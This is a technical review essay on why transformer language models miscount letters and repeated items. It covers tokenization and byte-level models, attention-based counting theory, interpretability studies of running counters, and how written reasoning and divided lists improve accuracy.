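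For a byte-level model, "strawberry" is ten tokens, one per letter. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) compares byte-level and ordinary models trained from scratch on the same text. Both were then trained further on 500 examples of each task in CUTE, a benchmark of letter edits such as inserting a letter into a word. The byte-level model with 24 layers scored 97.5% and the ordinary one 46.4%. When the CUTE examples made up only 1% of the further training text, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%. Access to the letters helped a great deal in both cases, but did not guarantee that the model learned to use them.

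Attention to individual letters seems to matter most. Many byte-level models save time by pooling bytes into word-sized units in their middle layers. In a 12-layer model, Edman and Fraser found that pooling in ten of the layers cut the score from 94.0% to zero. Restoring attention to single bytes in those layers raised it to 64.0%.

The effect of training data can easily be mistaken for an effect of tokenization. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model, and its CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 78.6%. But the conversion included extra training on CUTE-style tasks. Edman and Fraser give 72.9% for the equivalent ordinary model, presumably Olmo 3 with the same extra training. If so, bytes would account for only about 6 of the 22 points. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 50.8%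 and 54.2%, slightly below the original Olmo 3.

Converting a much newer model also brought a moderate gain. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued its training. Without written reasoning, its CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, and its score on a Chinese version rose from 81.6% to 93.9%. Again, some of the gain may come from the extra training, which included dictionary entries for about 12,000 Chinese characters. The converted model produces Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. CUTE tests spelling and editing, not counting, so all of these results bear on letter counting only indirectly.

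### Recent models, with and without written reasoning

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used letter counting to check that a model's reasoning setting has a real effect. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times each with it set to high. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%.

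With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the three r's in "raspberry" 95 times out of 100, but never correctly counted the three w's in the made-up word "waspbewwy". With reasoning on, it got both right every time. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in late 2025, leading models likewise could say how many r's are in "strawberry" but made mistakes on misspelled and invented words. It presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. That evidence is informal, but a correct answer about a famous word is clearly a poor test of counting.

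Some models still spelled the word out when reasoning was turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100% in this setting, but they broke the word into letters in 87% and 100% of their visible replies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 5.2% and 0.4% of replies, and their scores rose by 23 and 63 points when reasoning was turned on. Spelling a word out puts its letters into the text one by one, which removes the input problem. It also gives the network many more passes in which to count, so these gains do not measure the effect of tokenization alone.

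### Miscounts that hidden letters cannot explain

Even in letter counting, tokenization doesn't always hide the spelling from a model. Datta and colleagues used probes to find correct letter counts in the hidden states of models that went on to answer wrongly. The models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested also often miscounted lists of whole words, although counting "pear" as one item doesn't require knowing its letters.

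Dai and Fan saw frontier models lose count in an even simpler case, long rows of identical items. When each item is the same single token, a finer tokenizer could not help, because every item already has its own token.

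## How attention adds up a count, and what limited depth rules out

If each item in a long row of identical items is a single token, tokenization can't hide any of them, so a miscount must come from a later stage. The depth account blames too few layers, but whether that is right depends on how a transformer adds up a count.

### An average instead of a sum

Attention can't add directly, because the weights of each head sum to one and the result is always an average. Suppose earlier layers have marked each of n tokens with x = 1 if it matches the question and x = 0 if it doesn't, and k of them match. A head that attends evenly gives every token the weight 1/n, so it returns

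(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n = k/n

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses this step in a transformer with hand-chosen weights. Later layers then have to recover the count k from the fraction k/n, which gets harder as the text gets longer. Among 100 tokens, 20 matches give 0.20 and 21 give 0.21, a difference of 0.01. Among 10,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.0001. If other information in the hidden state disturbs the fraction by 0.001, the network can still distinguish 20 from 21 in the short text, but it can't reliably distinguish 20 from 25 in the long one.

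The fraction alone doesn't determine the count, either, because half the letters in both "ab" and "abab" are a's, although the counts are 1 and 2. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that a transformer layer without position information gives the same result for both. A start token, which many models place once at the beginning of every text, solves this. A head that attends evenly and reads 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else returns 1/n, from which later layers can work out the length n.

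With k/n and 1/n both in the hidden state, the output layer can pick the right number without dividing. Let its score for the number c be

score(c) = 2c · (k/n) − c² · (1/n) = (k² − (k − c)²) / n

This score is largest when c equals k, whatever k and n are. With 20 matches among 100 tokens, "20" scores 4.00, while "19" and "21" both score 3.99. In principle, one attention layer and an output layer can therefore count exactly. But the right number scores only 1/n higher than its neighbours, so noise can easily change which number scores highest, and the softmax gives neighbouring numbers almost the same probability. Larger weights would widen the gap, but they would also magnify the noise.

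### How attention and the MLP divide the work

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied which counting methods very small networks learn. The networks had to replace each token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs there, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. Most had one attention head followed by one MLP. Using 32 kinds of token and sequences of ten tokens, the researchers varied the size of the embeddings and the number of neurons in the MLP from 1 to 128 and trained each combination five times. They also worked out by hand weights that solve the task, to compare with the trained ones.

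They describe two methods. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens. Suppose a B attends equally to the start token and to every B, and ignores everything else. The start token gets half of the attention if the sequence has one B, and a quarter if it has three. The MLP needs only one neuron to get the count from this share. In inventory-based counting, attention only averages all the tokens, and the MLP has a separate neuron for each kind of token. The neuron for B responds only at a B, and its response depends on B's share of the average. This method takes at least 32 neurons.

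Small design details determined which method a network could use. Networks with a start token reached almost perfect accuracy with very few neurons. In the best two-neuron network, which got 99.9% right, the start token's share of attention tracked the count, although matching tokens got less attention than others rather than more. Without a start token, networks with ordinary softmax attention needed at least about 32 neurons and 32 embedding entries to come close to 100%. This is because softmax weights sum to one, so any mark that all tokens share averages to exactly one, whatever the count.

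Adding a second layer changed little. These networks had no information about position and could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so they differ from language models in ways that matter for counting. But they show that a single-layer network can learn exact counting methods, at least for ten tokens.

### When the vocabulary outgrows the hidden state

The inventory method needs a separate direction for each kind of token. Yehudai and colleagues study what happens when the vocabulary is too large for that. They first describe a histogram solution, in which each of m kinds of token has its own entry in the embedding. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", attention spread evenly over the tokens returns (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and the MLP picks out the entry for the letter being counted. This works perfectly if the embedding has d ≥ m entries.

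Large language models don't meet that condition. Qwen3-8B has about 37 times as many tokens in its vocabulary as entries in its hidden state, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. When m is at least 2d, at least two of the unit vectors must overlap by 1/√(2d − 1) or more. For d = 64 this minimum is about 0.089, so 50 copies of one token in that pair would throw off the count of the other by about 4.4.

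A network can avoid most of this interference by attending selectively. In the method that Yehudai and colleagues call CountAttend, a token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the MLP turns 1/c back into c. The embedding dimension then only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. However, attention scores must grow with the logarithm of the length to shut out other tokens. The MLP also needs a number of neurons proportional to the length, because an MLP of this type can only approximate the curve 1/x with straight segments, and each segment is accurate for just a few counts.

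That last requirement applies to networks that must output the count as a single value, so it is less of an obstacle for a language model than it seems. The one-neuron network of Behrens and colleagues avoids it by giving each possible count its own score, and a language model likewise has a separate score for every number token. They also show that selective attention can count 32 kinds of token with only about seven embedding entries, because small errors don't change which whole number is nearest.

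For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove a more general bound. They take N copies of one token followed by the token to count, then replace the N copies with the token whose embedding is closest. The right answer changes by N, but the input barely changes, so a network that responds smoothly must be wrong on at least one of the two sequences. The error is at least

N/2 − (H · K₁ · K₂)ᴸ · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

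Here L is the number of layers, H the number of heads, and R the length of the longest embedding. K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention matrices and the MLPs can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The bound is informative for small, shallow networks with modest weights, but not for large ones. With the vocabulary and hidden-state size of Qwen3-8B, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if R were 1 and H · K₁ · K₂ were 2, the subtracted term would be about 20 trillion with 36 layers. For 10,000 tokens, the guaranteed error would be far below zero, so the bound would rule out nothing.

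Yehudai and colleagues prove that, to find the highest count of any token in a sequence, a network must respond more steeply to its input as the vocabulary and the sequence length grow, which requires larger weights. The growth with vocabulary is polynomial, as they say, but the power is only 1/d. At the size of Qwen3-8B, doubling the vocabulary would raise the required steepness by about 6%. Length matters much more, because the required steepness grows with the square root of the length.

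Their training experiments used small networks with 16, 32 or 64 embedding entries, sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, and vocabularies of 16 to 512. Error rose with vocabulary size, and once the vocabulary was well above the number of embedding entries, the networks did no better than guessing the average count. With larger embeddings, this happened at larger vocabulary sizes. The paper's introduction calls it a clear phase transition, but its description of the results says accuracy "degrades steadily", which suggests a gradual decline more than a sudden one. All the networks trained for the same 3,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the worst ones were unable to count or just slow to learn.

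The most relevant test of the depth account kept the sequences at 100 tokens and the embeddings at 64 entries while adding layers and heads. The larger networks made smaller errors and could handle larger vocabularies, but all of them failed once the vocabulary grew large enough. More depth may have helped, but some of the networks also had more heads, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone.

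Yehudai and colleagues also gave lists of up to 30 numbers to four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to an inherent limit of the architecture. But no list contained more than eight different numbers, and each hidden state in these models has more than 2,000 entries, which is ample room for eight separate directions. Crowding is therefore an unlikely cause, and the large gap between models points to their training.

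### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theory can help identify problems that a network of limited depth cannot solve, regardless of training. A threshold gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a set value and 0 otherwise. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length, but no faster than some power of it. Yehudai and colleagues note that earlier work proved that transformers with bounded precision can solve only problems in this class.

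Counting is one of them. Chiang and Cholak review a construction from 1986 in which each gate in the first layer sums all the inputs and compares the total with its own threshold:

gate j outputs 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ − j + 0.5 > 0

With three matches among five items, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A gate in the next layer can detect "exactly three" by checking that gate 3 is on and gate 4 is off. A longer list needs more gates but no more layers, because the order of the items doesn't affect the total and so each gate can take all the items as input at once.

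Unlike a count, the result of a series of swaps depends on their order. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token represents a swap of two of them. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order, so no average over the swaps can give the result. Theorists have long believed that this task, called composing permutations, lies outside TC0 for five or more objects. Their main reason is that it is as hard as evaluating any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not", so if a fixed number of layers could solve it, a fixed number could also evaluate all such formulas.

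Even this limit applies only when inputs can grow without bound. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. If each round took three layers, a network with 36 layers could in principle follow about 4,000 swaps. The limit therefore can't explain why a network of that depth miscounts a dozen pieces of fruit.

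An extra layer provably helps with one variant of counting, which is finding how many times the most frequent token appears. Yehudai and colleagues consider a sequence in which each half lists distinct tokens, so the highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. To distinguish these cases, the final position needs information about the whole first half, but one attention layer can deliver only a limited number of bits. The number of heads, times the number of embedding entries, times the bits of precision per entry, must therefore grow in proportion to the length or the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. This argument doesn't apply to two layers, because every position can count its own token in the first layer and the final position can attend to the highest of those counts in the second. Depth therefore helps here, but the model needs only one additional layer, not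 one per item.

### Parity: possible but hard to learn

Parity is the best-known task that transformers can represent but rarely learn. The task is only to determine whether the number of matches is odd or even, which looks easier than counting them.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that a transformer with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, can't compute parity for all input lengths. The proof fixes a small fraction of the inputs at values that draw the first layer's attention, so that each hidden state there depends on only a few of the remaining inputs. Repeating this for the higher layers leaves an output that depends on a fixed number of inputs, however long the sequence is. Flipping any of the ignored inputs changes the parity but not the output. The same argument rules out exact counting.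 But real transformers use softmax attention, which can average over every position.

With softmax attention, parity becomes possible. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer with two layers and nine entries per hidden state that gave the right answer for sequences of up to 1,000 symbols. Its first layer computes k/n and marks the position whose number is k, and its second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. However, the output score shrinks as sequences get longer. For an even length n it is

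± 2 tanh(a) / n²

where a is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads favour odd or even positions. With a = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, can magnify such a small lead into near certainty. Yet when Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers on parity, the networks didn't learn it.

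*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this gap with average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no question is the average number of input symbols whose change would flip the answer. For parity it equals the input length n, because every change flips the answer. For whether ones outnumber zeros it grows only with √n, and for whether the first symbol is a one it is always 1. The paper proves that a transformer can compute a very sensitive function on long inputs only with large weights or strong magnification by layer normalisation. Tiny random changes to the weights then ruin the answers. Good solutions exist, but they are so isolated that training, which adjusts the weights in small steps, is unlikely to find and keep them.

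Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained transformers on sequences of 4 to 30 symbols, ten times for each length and task, and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. This fragility rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for less sensitive tasks. In networks that learned parity for 25 symbols, fragility jumped just as the error fell. The problem largely disappears if the network outputs the parity so far after each symbol, since each step then depends on only two values.

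The fraction k/n is insensitive, because changing one item moves it by only 1/n. The exact count, however, determines the parity, so a network that outputs the exact count has also determined whether it is odd or even. We should therefore expect transformers to learn rough counts easily and exact ones with difficulty, which matches what Dai and Fan saw in the early layers of their six models. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the difficulty begins, because it concerns the limit of very long inputs. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and not the one-directional transformers behind chatbots.

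Theory doesn't rule out counting in one pass, so the depth explanation needs evidence that the method trained networks actually use requires more layers than they have or loses precision along the way.

### A counter that advances from item to item

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for that method in trained models. Most of their text results come from Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, on lists of one to nine items. The logit lens proved too noisy for numbers, so they built CountScope, a form of activation patching. It uses a short prompt that lists a single placeholder item and then asks how many items there are. The researchers replace the placeholder's hidden states with those from one item in another list and let the model answer. If the states from the fifth "apple" make the model answer "5",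 they carry that count in a form the model can use.

This worked very well in lists of identical items, where the fifth item produced "5" with a probability of 1.00 and the ninth produced "9" with a probability of 0.84. The probabilities were much lower in lists of different fruits, though the paper calls the pattern slightly weaker. There, the fourth item produced "4" with a probability of 0.69, and the ninth produced "9" with a probability of only 0.12. The commas in these mixed lists carried a much clearer signal. The comma after the eighth item produced "9" with a probability of 0.90, as if it held the number of the next item.

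Zeroing the hidden states of the last item in the list lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.95 on average, more than for any other item. This doesn't fit a head that averages evenly over the list when the question arrives, because every item would then matter about equally. The model seems to keep a running count along the list and look it up at the end, much as Shan and colleagues found for records scattered through a longer text. When the researchers moved the last item of a short list into a longer one, the answer tended towards the longer list's count minus one, which suggests that the model searches for the highest count it can find rather than simply copying the last item's.

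The best evidence on how the running count grows comes from an experiment in which Hasani and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the first few items in one list with those of the last few items in another. If the model works out each count afresh from all earlier items, this swap should change the count only slightly. If the model instead adds one to the previous item's count, it should continue counting from where the other list ended. Replacing the first two items of a four-item list with the last two of a five-item list should then give 5 + 4 − 2 = 7.

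The researchers scored this by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. With two spliced items and the question placed before the list, the score was 0.90 out of a possible 1. With one item it was 0.23, and the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* shows that the predicted answer gained almost no probability. When the question came after the list, the score was never above 0.16. The step-by-step counter is therefore well supported when the question comes first, but much less so when the list does.

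The counter can also restart partway through a list. When a list had two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the count at the last apple was four, not six. A single orange between apples usually didn't interrupt the count. A counter that depends on the most recent items would behave this way, and the restarts mean that the running count may not be the correct answer to the question.

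### Does depth set the limit?

To find out where the counts arise, Hasani and colleagues transferred only the hidden states up to a given layer and let the model compute the rest. The counts from one to nine became readable one after another, from about layer 5 to about layer 16. The researchers conclude that larger counts require higher layers and that depth fundamentally limits counting.

The step-by-step counter suggests why this might be true. If each item gets its count by adding one to its neighbour's, and each step takes a layer, then the ninth item's count can be computed only after the other eight. On these figures, the count advances by one about every 1.4 layers. If that continued, a 28-layer network would run out of layers at around 17 items. But the experiment stopped at nine items, well before the last layer, so it didn't observe this limit.

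The order in which the counts appear has another possible explanation. Suppose the model computes every item's position in a single layer, with each item attending evenly to the start token and all items up to and including itself. The start token's share of attention is then 1/2 at the first item, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the eighth and 1/10 at the ninth. The first two values differ by 0.167 and the last two by only 0.011. If later layers gradually sharpen these differences, small counts will become readable before large ones, even though no count was computed from the one before it. Hasani and colleagues found that the hidden states for larger counts lie closer together, as this explanation predicts. Their chart of layers scales each count's probabilities to a maximum of one, so it doesn't show whether the larger counts ever became as readable as the smaller ones.

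So the layer-by-layer pattern is a correlation between count and depth, and it could reflect either a shortage of steps or a loss of precision. The splicing results favour a shortage of steps, but mainly for prompts that begin with the question. The study also did not vary depth. All four models it compared had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and differences between them could have many causes.

Some of the errors clearly don't come from a lack of layers. When the question came last, Qwen2.5 counted identical items correctly in 92% of cases with ordinary commas. Replacing some commas with other separators cut accuracy to 8%, as did repeating some commas. With no separators, accuracy was 97%. Hasani and colleagues used the same 28-layer network and at most nine items throughout, but the lists differed in how well they suited the model's method. An intervention on the hidden states also supports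 this explanation. When the researchers copied the first comma's state into all the later commas, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical items and by 0.97 for mixed ones, although the items were intact.

To test the depth explanation directly, researchers could train otherwise identical networks with, say, 14, 28 and 56 layers on the same data and record the largest count each gets right. If each item takes about one layer to count, doubling the depth should roughly double that number. If the limit comes from the shrinking difference between neighbouring counts, extra layers should help less, and cleaner marks or more precise attention should help at any depth. Dividing the items into smaller groups would help under either explanation, so the gains that Hasani and colleagues report from drawing dividing lines across a picture can't show which is right.

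## What changes when a model writes out its steps

Researchers can test the depth account by changing the number of layers, but they would have to train new networks. They can avoid this by letting an existing model write out its reasoning, which keeps the weights the same and changes only the number of sequential steps. If a model miscounts because it runs out of layers, it should do better when it can write before answering.

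### What a written token adds

Each written token carries a partial result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. If Qwen3-8B writes out twenty items at ten tokens each, it makes 200 passes, so it can use up to 7,200 layers in sequence instead of 36. Proofs that transformers can compute more by writing out steps rely on passing results forward in this way. In the constructions reviewed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the tokens hold the state of a simulated machine from one step to the next.

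Erasing a model's written steps just before it answers can test whether it needs them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, did this with small transformers that had learned to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, a task closely related to the cup-swapping task. Networks that wrote down the running arrangement after each step were right at every length, but with those steps erased, their accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Networks trained to answer directly did well on short inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Those with more layers stayed accurate on longer inputs than those with fewer.

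A real shortage of layers produces this pattern. He and colleagues prove that a model without its written steps can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth, which can only guess when the task is rearranging five objects. In theory, fixed depth is enough for counting, so if a trained model needs written steps to count, the reason must lie in the method it learned.

### Forming a count or reading one out

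Better accuracy with written steps doesn't show why the direct answer failed. Xue and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. On the construction hypothesis, the model never forms a finished count when it answers directly, but does so by writing out the steps. On the readout hypothesis, the count already exists in the hidden states, and writing helps the model use it. For example, a model might keep an accurate running count but have trouble turning a total of seventeen into the token "17". It could still write "1, 2, 3" beside the items, because each number is easy to predict from the one before, and then copy the last number as its answer.

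Writing out steps can also help by rearranging the input. If a model copies ten records out of a long passage, the copying takes many passes, but the records end up next to each other, which may make them much easier to count in one pass.

To separate these possibilities, we need to know how accurate the count is when the model answers without writing out steps, whether the final answer depends on the written steps, and whether writing them still helps when they contain no numbers.

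### How direct answers collect the items

Shan and colleagues built their test passages from Paul Graham's essays and inserted sentences that each reported one city's audit score. The model had to count these records. Direct answers failed as the number of records grew, but writing out the reasoning raised average accuracy in all 12 model groups. In passages of up to 20,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 45% to 97% for Qwen3-8B and from 55% to 99% for Gemma-4-31B.

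When a model answers directly, some of its attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once, which the researchers call broad retrieval. They measured the spread with entropy. If pⱼ is record j's share of the attention that a head gives to records, the effective number of records it covers is

e^H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

The effective number of records is ten when a head attends equally to ten records, and one when it attends to only one. For the 32 heads in Qwen3-8B that scored highest on broad retrieval, the effective number averaged 81% of the true number.

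Direct answers depend on these heads. When Shan and colleagues zeroed the output of those 32 heads at the answer position, Qwen3-8B's answer changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. In the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7% for the top six heads and 6.0% for random ones. The prompts had only one to five records, so the test covers a range where direct answers are mostly correct.

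To find when the information moves to the answer position, the researchers ran a patching experiment. They replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, then restored the original hidden states at those positions. Restoring them in the first layer brought the model's expected answer closer to the true count by about half of that count. Restoring them after layer 23 of Qwen3-8B made almost no difference, presumably because the information had already reached the answer position.

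Xue and colleagues found a different weakness in direct answers. In the standard version of their one-letter-per-turn task, the model saw 22 of one target letter and 18 of the other. The researchers inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last. The model then named the more frequent letter, either at once or after written reasoning. For each model, they fitted

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

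Here xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which target letter came at position i, and y is the model's final score for the first letter minus its score for the second. The integration weight wᵢ measures how much a letter at position i changes y, and it must be the same at every position for the model to count correctly.

Direct answers gave heavy weight to the last few letters, as already mentioned, but there was also a small peak at the start. In all but the two easiest conditions, where one letter led by six or eight out of 40, the models scored worse than if they had given each letter a 50% chance. The study's measure heavily penalises confident errors. Longer sequences made the answers worse, although the lead grew with the length.

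A lack of layers is a poor explanation for this failure, because the task doesn't require an exact count. A head that attends evenly to letters marked +1 and −1 returns 4/40, or 0.1, and the model needs only the sign. In Hahn and Rofin's theory, whether one symbol outnumbers another is also easy for transformers to learn. The models evidently don't average the letters this way here. The format may partly explain why, since Xue and colleagues note that a single prompt containing all the letters might produce different weights.

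Feedback didn't help either. When the models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each one whether they had been right, their direct answers became more confident but less accurate, and depended even more on the last letter.

### One item at a time

When a model writes out its reasoning, its attention to the records becomes much narrower. Just before Qwen3-8B wrote down the third, fourth and fifth records of one passage, a single head put 92%, 89% and 90% of its attention to records on the matching one. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval. When they switched off the 128 heads that did it most strongly, the model's rate of failing to write the correct next record rose by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for random heads. In Gemma-4-E4B, switching off just six such heads raised it by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random heads.

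The final count was wrong every time after these ablations, but this is weaker evidence. The heads stayed off while the model wrote the rest of its text, and switching off random heads also made the final count wrong in 37% of cases for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. There were only ten test cases per model.

A better test of the final step is whether the answer depends on the written text or on the original passage. Shan and colleagues kept the model's text fixed and zeroed the hidden states either at the records in the passage or throughout the written text. Zeroing them at the records left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 97% and Gemma-4-E4B's at 70%, while zeroing them throughout the written text reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. So by the time the model answers, it relies on what it has written and hardly needs the passage. The test doesn't show which part of the text matters, because it removes the numbers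 and the city names together.

Behaviour in the letter task fits this account. After the models reasoned in writing, the integration weights were nearly equal, so letters in the middle of the sequence affected the answer almost as much as those at the end. But when the models answered, their attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last few. The middle letters must therefore have influenced the answer by another route, most likely the written text. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters in order and wrote down intermediate counts, and the answer position attended to those counts.

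The length of the reasoning also favours the view that models construct the answer as they write. Reasoning grew much longer as the number of letters increased, but its length depended less on how close the two counts were. If the models were only reporting a difference they had already computed, 60 letters shouldn't require much more text than 20. But models that already had the answer might still write out a recount because their training examples did.

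The attention data don't rule out the readout explanation, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. A model that kept a running difference from turn to turn would hold the latest difference at the last letter, and the answer position attends most to that letter with or without reasoning. The researchers selected their examples for illustration, although they report that most others looked similar. They also didn't alter the written counts to see whether the answer changed.

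### Lists without numbers

Written steps can help even if they contain no numbers. Shan and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and told it to list each record after a dash, without numbering, and then give the total. On passages of about 10,000 tokens containing one to ten records, it produced a complete list and the right total in 297 of 300 cases. When it had to answer directly, it gave the wrong total for all ten test passages that contained ten records.

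This result is a problem for a simple version of the depth account. The text contains no running count, so the model can't carry one from the top layers of one pass to the bottom layers of the next. It has to work out the total from the finished list in a single pass. So 36 layers are enough to count ten records once the written steps have put them next to each other in a clean list. But finding records in a long passage also takes layers, so the direct run may have had too few left for counting.

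Shan and colleagues found something similar in networks they trained from scratch. Each network had four layers and had to count how many of 256 shuffled characters matched any of three given ones, with answers from 1 to 10. A network that first copied out the matching characters, without numbers, reached 95% accuracy, while one that answered directly levelled off at 21%. Four layers were evidently enough to count up to ten characters in a list containing only the matches. However, the copying network also had the advantage of training on every intermediate step, and each kind of network was trained only once.

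The researchers also looked for a counter inside unnumbered lists. They copied the hidden states from one list item onto the item before it, for example from the sixth onto the fifth. If the model uses those states to track its place in the list, it should skip the sixth record and write the seventh. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers copied each item's states back onto itself. In nearly all of the successful trials, the next record was also the one that followed in the passage.

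Shan and colleagues describe this as evidence of a counter that guides the list. But the copied states also contain the name of the sixth city, so a model that looks for the record after that city would write the seventh and continue correctly without counting. The researchers acknowledge that their patch moves content and progress together. The experiment shows that the hidden states encode the model's place in the passage, which it needs to avoid skipping or repeating records, but not that they encode that place as a number.

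### How small errors add up

Written reasoning replaces one difficult operation with many easy ones, each of which can fail. If every step fails independently with probability γ, and a correct total requires all N steps to succeed, then

accuracy = (1 − γ)^N

If a model mishandles each record with probability γ = 0.02, it gets a total over N = 20 records right with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ = 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of its totals are wrong. For ten records, accuracy would be about 82%. When Nγ is small, the formula is close to 1 − Nγ, but for twenty records that approximation gives 0.60, which is noticeably too low.

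Shan and colleagues fitted a version of this formula, with an added constant rate of failure, to the median accuracy of the 12 model groups. For record counts left out of the fit, its predictions were typically off by 3.6 points. But they estimated γ from the final answers and didn't measure how often individual steps failed. The formula also ignores errors that cancel out, as when a model skips one record and lists another twice.

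For direct answers, they assumed that the model rounds a noisy estimate of the total to the nearest whole number, and that the noise grows in proportion to the count. This fits less well, with a typical error of 15.2 points. If we set the noise to match the observed 30% accuracy at ten records in the shortest passages, the formula predicts about 80% at three records and 15% at twenty. The observed medians were 100% and zero, so accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts.

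Longer passages make each written step less reliable. Qwen3-32B averaged 73% with written reasoning and 29% without it on passages of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens with a single record, however, it got 14 of 30 answers right with reasoning and 22 of 30 when it answered directly. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model used up its limit of 4,096 tokens, mostly by repeating phrases, so those errors have little to do with counting.

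### Dividing the list in advance

Copying records works well when each has its own name, but identical items in a row have no names to tell them apart, and Dai and Fan found that reasoning typically didn't help there. In their paper on large-scale counting, Hasani and colleagues helped models count such rows by dividing lists such as "apple, apple, apple" with vertical bars and telling the models to count each part, write down the partial counts and add them up. Each part had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tested the bars and the written steps separately.

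| Model and list length | Undivided, direct | Undivided, with steps | Divided, direct | Divided, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama3-8B, 11–20 items | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 41–50 items | 4% | 5% | 75% | 52% |

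For most models, dividing the list and asking for steps worked only in combination. Asking for steps on an undivided list barely helped, and it made Llama3-8B much worse. That comparison is not quite a fair test of written reasoning, because the prompt only added "Let's count step by step" before demanding a final answer in a fixed format, so some models may have written few steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from the others partly because it reasons before answering by default, so it may have reasoned even when the prompt didn't ask for steps.

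Hasani and colleagues traced how the combination works in Qwen2.5-7B. They used CountScope, the patching tool from their earlier work, to read the count at each position. The count restarted at every bar, so the last item and last comma of a part held the number of items in that part alone. When the model wrote a partial count, its attention peaked on those two tokens, mainly in layers 19 to 23. Zeroing those tokens' hidden states made the correct partial count much less likely. One attention head in layer 22 mattered most for bringing these counts into the written steps, and another in the same layer for the final total.

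To test the addition step, the researchers swapped hidden states between two sets of written steps. Suppose one list has parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, for a total of 19, and another has parts of 5, 6 and 3, for a total of 14. After the researchers swapped the middle-layer states around the second partial count, the model favoured the totals that fit the exchanged numbers, here 21 and 12. So the partial counts determine the total. This is better evidence than the attention patterns, and the letter-counting study has no test of this kind.

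The restarting counter also helps explain why bars without written steps reduced accuracy. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's equaled the number of items in the largest part. The models sometimes reported the highest count they had reached instead of adding up the parts.

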